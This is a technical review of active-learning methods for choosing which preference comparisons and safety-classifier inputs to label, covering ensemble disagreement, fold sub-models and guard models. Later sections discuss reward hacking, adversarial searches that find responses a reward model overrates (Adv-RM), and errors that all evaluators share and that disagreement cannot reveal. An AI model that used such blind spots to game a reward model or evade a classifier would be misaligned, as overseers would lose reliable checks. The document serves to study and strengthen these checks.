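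The weak correlation may not be the whole explanation, though. Choosing the comparison with the highest spread out of 16 can help even if spread predicts error poorly. If both were normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.25 would put the chosen comparison at around the 68th percentile for error, compared with the 50th for a random one. The selected comparisons should therefore have been noticeably harder for the model, but labelling them brought no clear improvement.

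The experiment may have had too little room to show a gain. After training on the full dataset, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with the human labels only 62% of the time (±3 points over five seeds), 12 points above guessing. If 4,096 random labels already achieved most of those 12 points, a further improvement of one or two would have been hard to detect. The result rules out a large benefit on this task but not a modest one. Gleave and Irving add that summarisation is a narrow task, on which random selection may do unusually well, and that writing new pairs of summaries might produce more informative comparisons than a fixed pool contains.

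### Choosing responses for a reward model

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tested disagreement under more favourable conditions. It used 30 responses per prompt, tens of thousands of labels from a language-model judge, and an eight-billion-parameter language model to train as a reward model. The ensemble was 20 small networks on top of a frozen reward model. InfoMax, the pure uncertainty rule, used the same number of labels as random selection.

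The researchers then trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. They repeated this with four sets of prompts. The scores below are gains over the model before training, which scored 0.290. DeltaUCB is a rule for finding pairs with a large difference in quality. It chooses the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other.

| Prompts | Random | InfoMax | DeltaUCB |
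|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (60,000) | 0.278 | 0.297 | 0.339 |
| Skywork (80,000) | 0.223 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| Both sets combined (140,000) | 0.269 | 0.300 | 0.292 |
| Tulu 3 (272,000) | 0.360 | 0.306 | 0.383 |
| Average | 0.283 | 0.287 | 0.319 |

The researchers treat a difference below 0.02 as noise. By that standard, InfoMax tied with random selection on the UltraFeedback prompts, did slightly better on two other sets, and did clearly worse on Tulu 3. On average it was 0.004 ahead, which is no real advantage.

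Even the small leads may come partly from tuning. The researchers chose each active method's settings from a grid of 12 combinations, based on its results on RewardBench 2. Random selection has no such settings, so it didn't benefit from this. If 12 runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.011, the best of them will be about 0.018 above average, which is close to InfoMax's lead of 0.019 on the UltraFeedback prompts.

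DeltaUCB beat random selection on all four sets, which is less likely to be due to chance. But when the researchers repeated its selection process with five seeds, its average gain was 0.282, compared with 0.339 in the table and 0.278 for random selection. The two experiments may have used different settings, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The more favourable results suggest that a good selection method needs about 40,000 comparisons to match a reward model trained on all 60,000 without active selection.

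The cross-validation proposal avoids two possible weaknesses of InfoMax, which uses a separate range for each response and has to label a pair for every prompt. InfoMax's ensemble was also built on a reward model that already had extensive training, whereas the final reward model started from an ordinary language model. Comparisons that are hard for the ensemble might therefore not be the most useful ones for training the final model.

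### Effects on the language model

The result was clearer when the researchers used the same datasets to train language models directly with DPO. Random pairs raised the average score on tests of mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general chat by 0.046, while InfoMax pairs raised it by only 0.016. The researchers treat differences of up to 0.008 here as noise. InfoMax also did worse than random selection on the other three prompt sets. DeltaUCB raised the score by 0.120.

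With IPO, a related training method, the InfoMax pairs lowered the language model's score on a school mathematics test from 0.758 to almost zero, while random pairs raised it by 0.066.

The quality of the chosen responses probably explains much of this. DPO trains the language model to favour the preferred response in each pair over the rejected one, so the model gains little when both are mediocre. The judge gave InfoMax's preferred responses an average of only 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for random pairs, because InfoMax favoured weak models. InfoMax's preferred and rejected responses were also close in quality, with an average gap of 0.5 points, compared with 1.0 for random pairs and 2.6 for DeltaUCB.

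A reward model doesn't imitate the responses it sees, so it can benefit from comparisons that are useless for DPO. One baseline in *ActiveUltraFeedback* pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes the first is better, so it needs no labels. With DPO on the UltraFeedback prompts, this baseline produced the best language model of any method, with a gain of 0.137. It also produced the worst reward model, with a gain of 0.100 on RewardBench 2. An experiment that measures only the language model can therefore mislead a team that wants a better reward model.

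In the simulated control tasks, the choice of method mattered less at this stage. Policies trained on the reward models from all five active methods performed about equally well, matching or falling slightly short of policies trained on the true rewards.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* also evaluated the language model, and found no consistent gain from active selection. The result is weaker evidence against using disagreement than the title suggests, because the paper's selection rule doesn't use an ensemble. The rule first picks the prompts on which the language model's own responses vary most, then picks the pairs from those prompts whose implied rewards are furthest apart. The second step favours pairs with a clear predicted winner, which is nearly the opposite of choosing pairs where the prediction is uncertain.

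Random selection was nonetheless a strong baseline. The researchers trained four language models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on comparisons of their own latest responses. Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 each supplied the labels in turn. When a strong open reward model was the judge, it preferred the trained version of Qwen3 1.7B to the starting version 50% to 60% of the time under both selection methods. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, active selection did worse than random selection. It also made each cycle of selection and training take 20.2 times as long.

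The rule did help with one fragile model, Gemma 2B. In the harmlessness experiments, random selection lowered its scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because the model collapsed in some runs. With active selection, its average score stayed within half a point of where it started. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

### Deciding which prompts need a label

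The best evidence for using disagreement to choose what to label in language tasks comes from Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*. They note that several recent methods, including one by Asghari and co-authors (2026), use labels more efficiently by choosing responses better, but treat every prompt as equally worth labelling. AERO collects labels only for prompts on which an ensemble disagrees.

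The ensemble is a set of 20 small reward networks that share a pretrained encoder. They all train on the same comparisons from different starting weights, so their disagreement comes from random seeds and not from missing data. In each round, the current language model writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts. For each prompt, AERO counts how many networks give each response their highest score, and calculates the vote entropy:

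−Σ_j v_j log v_j,

where v_j is the share of networks that favour response j. If all 20 networks favour the same response, the vote entropy is 0. If ten favour one response, six another and four a third, it is 1.03. In a sample of rounds, the median was 0.41, and the networks were unanimous on at least a tenth of the prompts.

An automatic threshold then splits each round's prompts by vote entropy. For a prompt with high entropy, AERO takes the response that one randomly chosen network scores highest and pairs it with the response whose reward difference from it varies most across the networks. An outside judge compares the two. Choosing the second response this way uses the spread of reward differences, as the cross-validation method could. For a prompt with low entropy, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. AERO skips pairs that look close to even. The language model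 trains on both kinds of label, but the reward networks train only on the judge's labels.

The judge in these experiments was an eight-billion-parameter reward model. Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with online DPO, which labels two responses to every prompt without any selection, and with SEA, an earlier active method. The table gives the final length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a version of GPT-4 compares the model's answers with a fixed set of answers. The number of labels is in brackets.

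| Language model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO matched or beat SEA with about a third fewer labels, and beat online DPO with fewer than half as many. The comparison with online DPO doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement, because AERO also chooses from ten times as many responses and adds the ensemble's own labels. On Arena-Hard, another test of general ability, the 8B models scored about the same after a correction for style: 17.2% for AERO, 17.7% for online DPO and 17.0% for the model before this training.

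A further experiment on Llama 3.2 1B does isolate the effect of routing. Singhal and colleagues left the rest of AERO unchanged but sent randomly chosen prompts to the judge, in the same average proportion. Averaged over three seeds, routing by disagreement gave a higher win rate than random routing at every label budget, and it did better overall in each of the three paired runs. If the two methods were equally good, routing by disagreement would still win all three runs one time in eight, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming. The same reward model supplied the labels and determined the win rates.

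The random version was also at a disadvantage because it left the ensemble to label many prompts on which its members disagreed, so the language model probably learned from more wrong labels. AERO's advantage could come from avoiding those mistakes, from learning more from the judge's labels, or from both. A team that leaves the unselected comparisons unlabelled would get only the second benefit, and the experiment doesn't show how large that is.

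Another result suggests that most of the judge's labels weren't needed. In single runs, sending a fixed 15% of prompts to the judge gave a win rate of 66.2% after 10,400 labels, and sending 65% gave 66.8% after 39,800. The ensemble's own labels agreed with the judge on 76% of the pairs that Singhal and colleagues checked, which was apparently good enough for training. They didn't try random routing at 15%, so it isn't clear whether choosing prompts by disagreement was necessary to get by with so few labels.

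### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in so many respects that their results don't contradict each other directly.

| Study | How it chose | Labels from | Candidates | What it judged | Result against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* | Information gain | Simulated annotator | Simulated movements | Reward model | Level or better |
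| Gleave and Irving | Variance of probabilities | People | Existing summaries | Reward model | No significant difference |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* (InfoMax) | Range of plausible probabilities | Language model | Responses from 30 models | Both | Reward model about level, language model worse |
| Singhal and colleagues | Vote entropy | Reward model | Current model's responses | Language model | Better |
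| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Entropy and reward margin, no ensemble | Reward models and GPT-5 | Current model's responses | Language model | No consistent difference |

Some of the successes and failures differ in where their labels came from. Neither experiment that used human labels was a clear success. A reward model used as a judge gives the same answer every time, and its preferences may be easier for another neural network to learn than those of a crowd. But InfoMax also used consistent labels from a model and gained almost nothing, so the label source can't be the only cause.

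The candidate pool probably matters as much. AERO's candidates all came from the language model in training, so the ensemble could disagree only about responses that this model might give. In InfoMax's case, the ensemble could also disagree about erratic answers from weaker models. Random selection also benefits from a varied pool, because any two responses from 30 models are likely to differ in useful ways. None of these experiments changed only the pool while keeping the disagreement score fixed, but a team that wants to use such a score would be sensible to start with its own model's current responses.

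The experiments also differ in what they compare and what they measure. AERO's saving of a third is relative to SEA, which already chooses comparisons actively, and its advantage over random selection includes the effect of the ensemble's own labels. Of the language experiments, only those by Gleave and Irving and in *ActiveUltraFeedback* measured the accuracy of a reward model trained on the selected comparisons, which is what the cross-validation method is meant to improve. In both, selecting by uncertainty alone did about as well as selecting at random. Current evidence therefore suggests a small benefit, if any, from using fold disagreement to choose what to label.

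A small benefit could still be worthwhile when people supply the labels. Across three runs on Llama 3.2 1B, AERO used about 93 more GPU hours than online DPO and 110,200 fewer labels. At $10 an hour, a high estimate, the extra computing would cost $930. At a dollar each, the low end of Lambert's estimate for human preference data, the labels would have cost $110,200, so the method would pay for itself even if it saved only 1% as many labels. At a tenth of a cent each, a typical price for a simple AI label, they would have cost only $110, and selection would lose money. Researchers who use cheap AI labels therefore have good reason to call selection wasteful, but it can still save money for a team that pays experts.

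A direct test of fold disagreement would need no new labels. A team could hide the labels in an existing set of human comparisons, as Gleave and Irving did, and reveal only those that each method selects. The test would compare selection by the spread of fold sub-models, selection by the spread of models trained on all the data with different seeds, and random selection. With the standard deviation of 0.011 that *ActiveUltraFeedback* measured for DeltaUCB on RewardBench 2, five runs of each method would have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.02. With the 0.025 it measured for a more random selection method, the same chance would take 25 runs of each.

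## How could sub-model spread choose test inputs for a safety classifier?

A safety classifier's decision changes only at its threshold T, so labels are more useful for inputs that some sub-models score above T and others score below it. Similarly, engineers checking designs against a safety limit need to know which designs would break, but they don't need the exact stress in a part far below its breaking point.

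### Criteria that target the threshold

Ben Salem and colleagues adapt three criteria from this kind of engineering to the UP distribution. They give formulas for the criteria but report no tests of them. For a classifier, x is a text, s_i(x) is its score from the sub-model trained without fold i, and w_i(x) is that sub-model's weight.

Targeted mean square error is, despite its name, a probability in this version. It is the weighted share of sub-models whose scores lie within a fixed distance ε of the threshold:

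Σ_i w_i(x) × (1 if |s_i(x) − T| ≤ ε, otherwise 0).

It favours texts that most sub-models score as borderline. A larger ε makes the search more exploratory.

Bichon's expected feasibility uses a window that widens as the sub-models disagree:

Σ_i w_i(x) × max(ε_x − |s_i(x) − T|, 0), with ε_x = 2σ(x),

where σ(x) is the standard deviation of the sub-models' scores. A text ranks highly if the sub-models disagree a lot and their scores are close to the threshold relative to that disagreement. Ranjan's criterion works in the same way but uses squares, so a sub-model inside the window contributes ε_x² − (s_i(x) − T)². If every score is inside a window of two standard deviations, the total simplifies to three times the variance minus the squared distance between the average score and T.

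Ben Salem and colleagues describe ε_x as proportional to the standard deviation, but the symbol they use stands for the variance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance is much smaller than the standard deviation, so a developer who copies the formulas could end up with a window too narrow to contain any scores.

Three invented texts show how the criteria differ. All five sub-models have equal weight, T is 0.5 and ε is 0.1.

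| | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-model scores | 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.48, 0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 |
| Sub-models that flag it | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Spread | 0.039 | 0.0002 | 0.041 |
| Targeted mean square error | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Smoothed version | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Bichon's criterion | 0.199 | 0.015 | 0.137 |
| Ranjan's criterion | 0.117 | 0.0006 | 0.065 |
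| Variance of the decisions | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

Plain spread ranks text C first, although all five sub-models would flag it. Targeted mean square error gives text A a value of zero because none of its scores is between 0.4 and 0.6, even though the sub-models split three to two on whether to flag it. Ben Salem and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of a distribution made of separate predictions.

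Their repair replaces the window with a bell curve centred on the threshold, so that every sub-model contributes to the score. With a standard deviation of 0.1, each sub-model contributes exp(−(s_i(x) − T)² / (2 × 0.1²)), leaving out a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Text A's score rises from 0 to 0.16. But a text that all five sub-models scored at 0.32 would get 0.20, so the smoothing removes the zero without making the criterion respond to disagreement between sub-models.

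Counting votes does take the threshold into account. The variance of the decisions, which corresponds to the variance of predicted choices for comparisons, is zero for text C and 0.24 for both A and B, though a label for B might only confirm that the moderation policy is unclear. Bichon's and Ranjan's criteria both rank A first and B last. Bichon's also can't miss a split among five equally weighted sub-models, because when scores fall on both sides of the threshold, the window is always wide enough to include at least one of them. A simpler rule with the same effect here would be to keep only the texts on which the votes split, then rank those by spread.

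The scale of the scores also matters. A classifier for a rare kind of harm might have a threshold of 0.02, and a window of 0.1 around it would include most harmless messages. The developer could first convert the scores to log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Vote counts are the same on either scale, but they depend on the threshold suiting each sub-model, and a sub-model trained on less data may score everything slightly lower than the master model. The developer could correct for this by giving each sub-model its own threshold, set so that all of them flag the same share of ordinary messages.

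### Harmful content in a large pool

Moderation teams usually have far more unlabelled text than they can read, and little of it is harmful. Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017% (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, 2022). A team that labels at random would therefore read about 2,500 prompts for each one about self-harm.

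Markov and colleagues scored a large random sample of production text with their current classifier, then drew each labelling batch from it. They chose some texts at random, some from those scoring above a threshold, and some from those scoring closest to 0.5. To keep any one kind of source from dominating the batch, they weighted groups of texts by the square root of their size.

They compared this mixture with purely random selection. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled public examples and went through three rounds. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 production texts and people labelled about 2,000 of them.

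| Content | Share of random selections | Share of active selections |
|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |

A batch of 2,000 would contain about 37 self-harm examples with active selection and two with random selection. The classifier also improved more with active selection in every category. But the experiment didn't test the three sources separately. Choosing texts with high scores would by itself raise the share of harmful content, so the contribution of uncertainty is unknown.

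The same team used two-fold cross-validation to choose which existing labels people should recheck. They periodically split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it hadn't seen. If the prediction contradicted the recorded label, they flagged the example. People then checked a random sample of the flagged examples, and if more than 30% had the wrong label, annotators relabelled all the flagged examples.

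Closeness to the threshold is an alternative to disagreement for predicting errors on unlabelled examples. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) compared the two in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, using preference models, which estimate the probability that one response is better than another and so have a natural threshold of 50%. They trained five models of 1.5 billion parameters, each on about 10,000 comparisons from a separate set of prompts. Fold sub-models, by contrast, each learn from all parts of the data but one. A language model supplied the labels. On 37,614 new comparisons, the five models' average prediction was wrong 24.3% of the time.

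| Comparisons ranked by | Error rate in the top 10% | Chance that an error outranks a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the average to 50% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Variance of the probabilities | 40.6% | 67% |
| Information gain | 39.7% | 65% |

Every 1,000 labels would turn up 475 errors if inputs were chosen by closeness to 50%, 406 if chosen by variance, and 243 if chosen at random. This is evidence against ranking text B last, since a classifier makes many of its mistakes near its threshold. But some of the errors near 50% were probably close calls, and correcting those would teach the model little. The test also didn't measure how much a model improved after training on the errors.

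### Hard examples for guard models

Many recent safety classifiers, known as guard models, are language models that write out some reasoning before giving a verdict. Their output varies between attempts, so a single guard model can give different verdicts on the same input. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a guard model judge each training example several times and called the example hard if some verdicts were right and others wrong. They then trained three more models on different subsets of the data, added the examples that were hard for those models, and gave extra weight to examples with more wrong verdicts. A guard model trained on the combined set did better than one trained only on the first model's hard examples.

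This partly supports refitting on subsets, because models with different training data found useful examples that one model had missed. But every example already had a label, so the method chose which examples to emphasise in training, not which ones people should label. It also measured each model's inconsistency with itself rather than disagreement between models. It skipped any example that a model got wrong every time, even if correcting it might have been useful.

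The gain from such examples can be small. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) used four attempts per prompt and treated a prompt as difficult if two or three were correct. It left out prompts with fewer correct attempts to avoid mislabelled ones. Repeating the difficult prompts in a second round of training improved performance by 0.5%.

Google has reported far larger savings from sending only confusing cases to experts, cutting training data by up to 10,000 times with no loss of performance. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises the method. A language model first labels a large pool of examples. Clustering then finds places where examples labelled positive and negative overlap, and experts label only those examples. The team retrains the model and repeats the process, tracking how much more the model agrees with the experts than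 it would by chance. Better labels could explain much of the saving, since the method changes who does the labelling as well as what they label.

When harm is extremely rare, even a good ranking needs a better pool of candidates. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, looked for search advertisements that become offensive only in combination with a particular query, such as a "night out" dress shown to someone looking for a child's graduation dress. They linked advertisements with similar images and landing pages in a graph and spread the "offensive" label from known cases to their neighbours. They then drew borderline pairs of queries and advertisements from the enlarged set, and people labelled several thousand of them. A large model trained on these labels labelled millions more pairs to train the small model that Google deployed. In a live test, the small model cut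 the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with an older classifier, with no increase in false alarms. The test covered the whole system, so it doesn't measure how much the choice of examples contributed.

A team could combine similarity to known cases with fold disagreement, using the graph to collect a few hundred thousand plausible candidates and the sub-models to choose a few thousand for people to read. It would be better to divide rare categories evenly among the folds. With 50 labelled self-harm examples and five folds, each fold would get ten. Random assignment could put 6 in one fold and 15 in another, and the sub-models would then disagree partly because some had seen fewer examples.

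### Writing inputs that provoke disagreement

A pool can only reveal errors on the kinds of text it contains. The alternative is to generate new inputs on which the models disagree. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, did this for simulated agents. Their method, ReQueST, uses a learned model of the agent's surroundings to construct an imaginary sequence of events τ, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The method looks for the sequence that maximises

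J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J is an acquisition score, p(τ) is the probability of the sequence under the learned model, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. Reddy and colleagues used four acquisition scores in turn. One was disagreement among reward models trained with different random seeds, measured by a formula that is mathematically equivalent to information gain. The others favoured high predicted rewards, to catch behaviour that the model overrated, low predicted rewards, to collect unsafe examples, and sequences unlike any already labelled.

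Reddy and colleagues designed a navigation task in which ordinary behaviour during training would rarely bring the agent near a trap it had to avoid, which favoured invented queries. The reward model trained with ReQueST detected every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Reward models trained only on behaviour from the training environment detected none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. A fairer comparison was with random samples from the same generator. Using the four scores together gave a clearly better result than random sampling in a car-racing game, and faster learning in navigation and digit recognition. A program supplied all the labels in these experiments.

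The best value of λ depended on the task. Navigation required unrealistic queries, while car racing worked best with fully realistic ones. A person may also struggle to label an unrealistic query. For a text classifier, a string of nonsense might make the sub-models disagree as much as possible, but we would learn little from its label about the messages people send.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, brought generated queries to language reward models. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, a response earns

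R₁ − c × R₂,

provided the target scores it above its average for ordinary responses to that prompt. Any other response earns less. A filter then keeps only responses for which this quantity is far above its usual range.

The weight c was 8 or more in the experiments. With equal weights, the formula measures plain disagreement, and the search can settle on responses that both models score highly but one scores higher. In a test with simulated human preferences, the target seriously misjudged 93% of the responses found by the full method, compared with 16% when the weights were equal. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative one among the generated responses (−0.70). Low disagreement was therefore little help in identifying good responses, though extreme disagreement usually indicated a bad one.

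Bukharin and colleagues repaired the reward model without new human labels. They paired each generated response with an ordinary response that the model scored above average, and recorded the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrained the model from scratch, and repeated the process once. After the second round, the search no longer found errors. Adding many more pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the generated responses were too alike.

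Language models trained with the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, but the reward models' score on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The repair mainly helped with responses that a language model produces when optimising hard for reward, and a standard test set contains few of those. The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

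The automatic labels were not always right. When people judged samples of the pairs found for three large reward models, they confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% as errors. Having people check all 2,000 pairs from two rounds would cost $2,000 to $20,000, at $1 to $10 each. A safety classifier would need human labels in any case, because a text on which two classifiers disagree could be harmful or harmless, and there is no safe default like "the ordinary response is better". The search also misses mistakes that both models make.

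### Whether generated inputs save labels

Formenti and colleagues used their five preference models to train two language models in a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The Leader answers a prompt, then the Follower sees that answer and writes an alternative. Training rewards the Follower for making the five preference models disagree about which answer is better, and the Leader for keeping that disagreement low. It also penalizes each language model for drifting from its starting version.

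After training, the average variance of the five predictions on 2,500 new prompts rose from 0.005 to 0.014. Formenti and colleagues called a comparison a candidate for labelling if its variance was in the top 10% for the untrained pair of models. The trained pair produced candidates 33.7% of the time. A language model then judged 1,600 comparisons from each pair:

| | Untrained pair | Trained pair |
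|---|---|---|
| Candidates that were also errors, as a share of all comparisons | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| The same, counting only clear errors | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Error rate among all comparisons | 34.3% | 19.4% |

The game more than doubled the number of useful candidates per comparison generated, but labelling a comparison costs more than generating one. Errors made up 29.7% of the trained pair's candidates and roughly 44% of the untrained pair's (4.4% out of about 10%). Even random comparisons were errors more often than the trained pair's candidates. Counting only clear errors, the rates were roughly 21% for the trained pair and 26% for the untrained pair. A team with a fixed labelling budget would therefore have found more errors by generating many ordinary comparisons and labelling those with the highest variance. The generated errors might still be more useful if they are of kinds that seldom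 appear in ordinary responses, but Formenti and colleagues didn't test this by retraining the preference models on what they found.

Their work does show why generating new comparisons needs a different criterion from selecting existing ones. Closeness to 50% was the best way to find errors among existing comparisons, but a Follower rewarded for it could copy the Leader's answer, because two identical responses always give exactly 50%. Rewarding variance avoids this, because all five models agree when the responses are identical. The Follower also did better when it trained against a Leader that adapted. It satisfied every instruction in 35% of prompts on a standard test, compared with 28% when the Leader stayed fixed.

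For a safety classifier, a generator rewarded for targeted mean square error would have a similar shortcut, since it could write texts that all the sub-models score close to the threshold. Bichon's or Ranjan's criterion would instead reward it for disagreement among the sub-models near the threshold. Either would also guide training better than a vote count, which stays at zero until at least one sub-model changes its decision. The developer could add ReQueST's realism term, have people label the generated texts, and count the errors found per hundred labels. If texts chosen from the pool using the same sub-models yield more errors per hundred labels, the labels should go to those texts.

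## Which errors does disagreement fail to show?

Disagreement fails to show common-mode errors, which all the members of an ensemble make together. For example, if the people who labelled a set of comparisons tended to choose the longer answer when they were in a hurry, their choices are in every fold, and every sub-model learns to reward length. Given a padded answer and a short, correct one, all five sub-models prefer the padded answer by about the same margin. Their spread is close to zero, so the comparison goes to the bottom of the labelling queue.

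Fold sub-models share almost everything that could cause such an error. They have the same architecture, start from the same pretrained language model and are trained on labels from the same people. Any two also share most of their training data, 75% with five folds and 89% with ten.

The pretrained model can bias a reward model even when the labels are good. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical comparisons with identical settings, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They scored every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words about freedom and success relatively high, while the Gemma versions favored words about love and friendship. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first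 third of training and then stopped narrowing. About 100,000 comparisons largely removed it, but models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both. Five sub-models built on Llama, each trained without a different fifth of the comparisons, would all lean the same way, so their disagreement wouldn't reveal the bias.

### The part of the error that disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of an ensemble's error shows up as disagreement. They use "judge" for any model that scores responses, including a reward model. In the simplest version of their analysis, judge j's score for a response is

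r_j = q + c + u_j,

where q is the response's true quality, c is an error that all the judges share, and u_j is an error specific to judge j. (This leaves out the prompt offsets, which don't affect comparisons.) The errors are independent of each other and average zero over the possible responses, and the specific errors all have the same variance.

Averaging J judges leaves the shared error untouched and shrinks the specific errors:

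error variance of the mean = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Disagreement is the spread of the judges' scores around their mean. The shared error is in both the scores and the mean, so it cancels:

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

Geometrically, five judges' scores are a point in five-dimensional space. A shared error, which shifts all five scores by the same amount, moves the point parallel to the line where all five scores are equal. Disagreement depends only on the point's distance from that line, which is measured at right angles (orthogonally) to it, so a shared error doesn't change the disagreement.

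Take five judges and two regions of prompts:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shared error | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Variance of each specific error | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Error variance of the mean | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.08 | 0.72 |

A single judge is equally unreliable in both regions, with a total error variance of 1. The mean of the five judges is much less reliable in region 1, but disagreement is nine times as high in region 2. A team that labels where the judges disagree would therefore spend its money on region 2, where the mean is already more accurate.

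No formula can detect an error that all the judges share from their scores alone. Suppose all five judges score a long answer two points above a short one. The long answer may be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and all the judges may overrate length by two points. The scores are the same in both cases, so any formula applied to them gives the same result. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result that adding any pattern to the true quality and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every score unchanged. Telling the two cases apart requires either information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about where the errors come from.

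### Why disagreement can still find thin data

Cross-validation supplies such an assumption for errors that come from having too little data, because the developer knows how much data the sub-models share. In the earlier example of a model that predicts the average of some numbers, the sampling errors of any two sub-models have a correlation of 0.75 with five folds, because the two share 75% of their training data. Most of the sampling error is therefore shared, but the ratio between the shared and specific parts is fixed, so multiplying the spread by the jackknife factor of K − 1 recovers the total. If one prediction has twice the spread of another, its sampling variance is also about twice as large, including the part that the sub-models have in common.

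The objection therefore doesn't defeat the main argument for the method. If a dataset has 12 comparisons about Portuguese tax law, leaving out a fold removes two or three of them, and the predictions on tax questions will change. The fixed ratio doesn't hold when the dataset has no such comparisons to leave out. It also doesn't apply to errors from the pretrained model or the labellers' habits, since removing a fold changes neither. Real reward models have all these kinds of error at once, which may partly explain why Gleave and Irving found only a weak correlation between spread and error.

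Some of the errors that disagreement misses would be easy to correct. If Llama's preference for freedom over love is out of line with what people want, a few hundred well-chosen labels might fix it, but the sub-models will never disagree enough to trigger a request for them. More labels would help less if the error came from the labellers, because the same people working under the same conditions would probably repeat it.

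### How many judges an ensemble is worth

If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, and all the judges are equally accurate, the mean of J judges is as reliable as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In region 1, ρ is 0.9 and the five judges are worth 5/4.6, or 1.09. In region 2, ρ is 0.1 and they are worth 3.57. Adding judges can never raise the number above 1/ρ. For the sampling error of five fold sub-models, where ρ is 0.75, the formula gives 1.25, and for ten it gives 1.11. These figures don't yet count the errors that come from a shared pretrained model.

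Judges from different companies do better, but not by much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. 100 people had already answered each question, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

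Some of those errors were probably close calls that divided people too. But on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, it was worth 1.99. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have since been replaced by newer ones, so a panel of current models could give different results.

Groups of judges with the same average error correlation can also differ in how often every judge fails at once. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and no two judges' errors are correlated. If the third is wrong exactly when one of the first two is wrong and the other is right, all three are never wrong together. If the third is instead wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*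 (2026) reports that 17 models all failed on 5.2% of problems in a mathematics benchmark, about two and a half times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 52 models never all failed on the same question. Measuring this rate requires counting the shared failures, which requires correct answers.

Afrin and Shihab measured the same effects in small reward models. In one test, a language model wrote 32 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the ensemble picked the response to each prompt with the highest average score. Four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Averaging seems to reduce exaggerated scores more than it improves the choice. When the ensemble grew from one reward model to four, the amount by which it overrated its pick fell from 1.19 to 0.80 with one language model and from 1.27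 to 0.69 with another. The quality lost by not picking the best response fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

A second test used school mathematics problems, so the researchers could check the answers exactly. At least one of the language model's 32 attempts was correct on about 37% of the test problems. Using the average score of five judges to choose an attempt gave a correct answer on 10% of the problems, and using the best single judge gave one on 7.5%. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. Only about 3% of the model's attempts were correct, so the judges had very few good answers to find.

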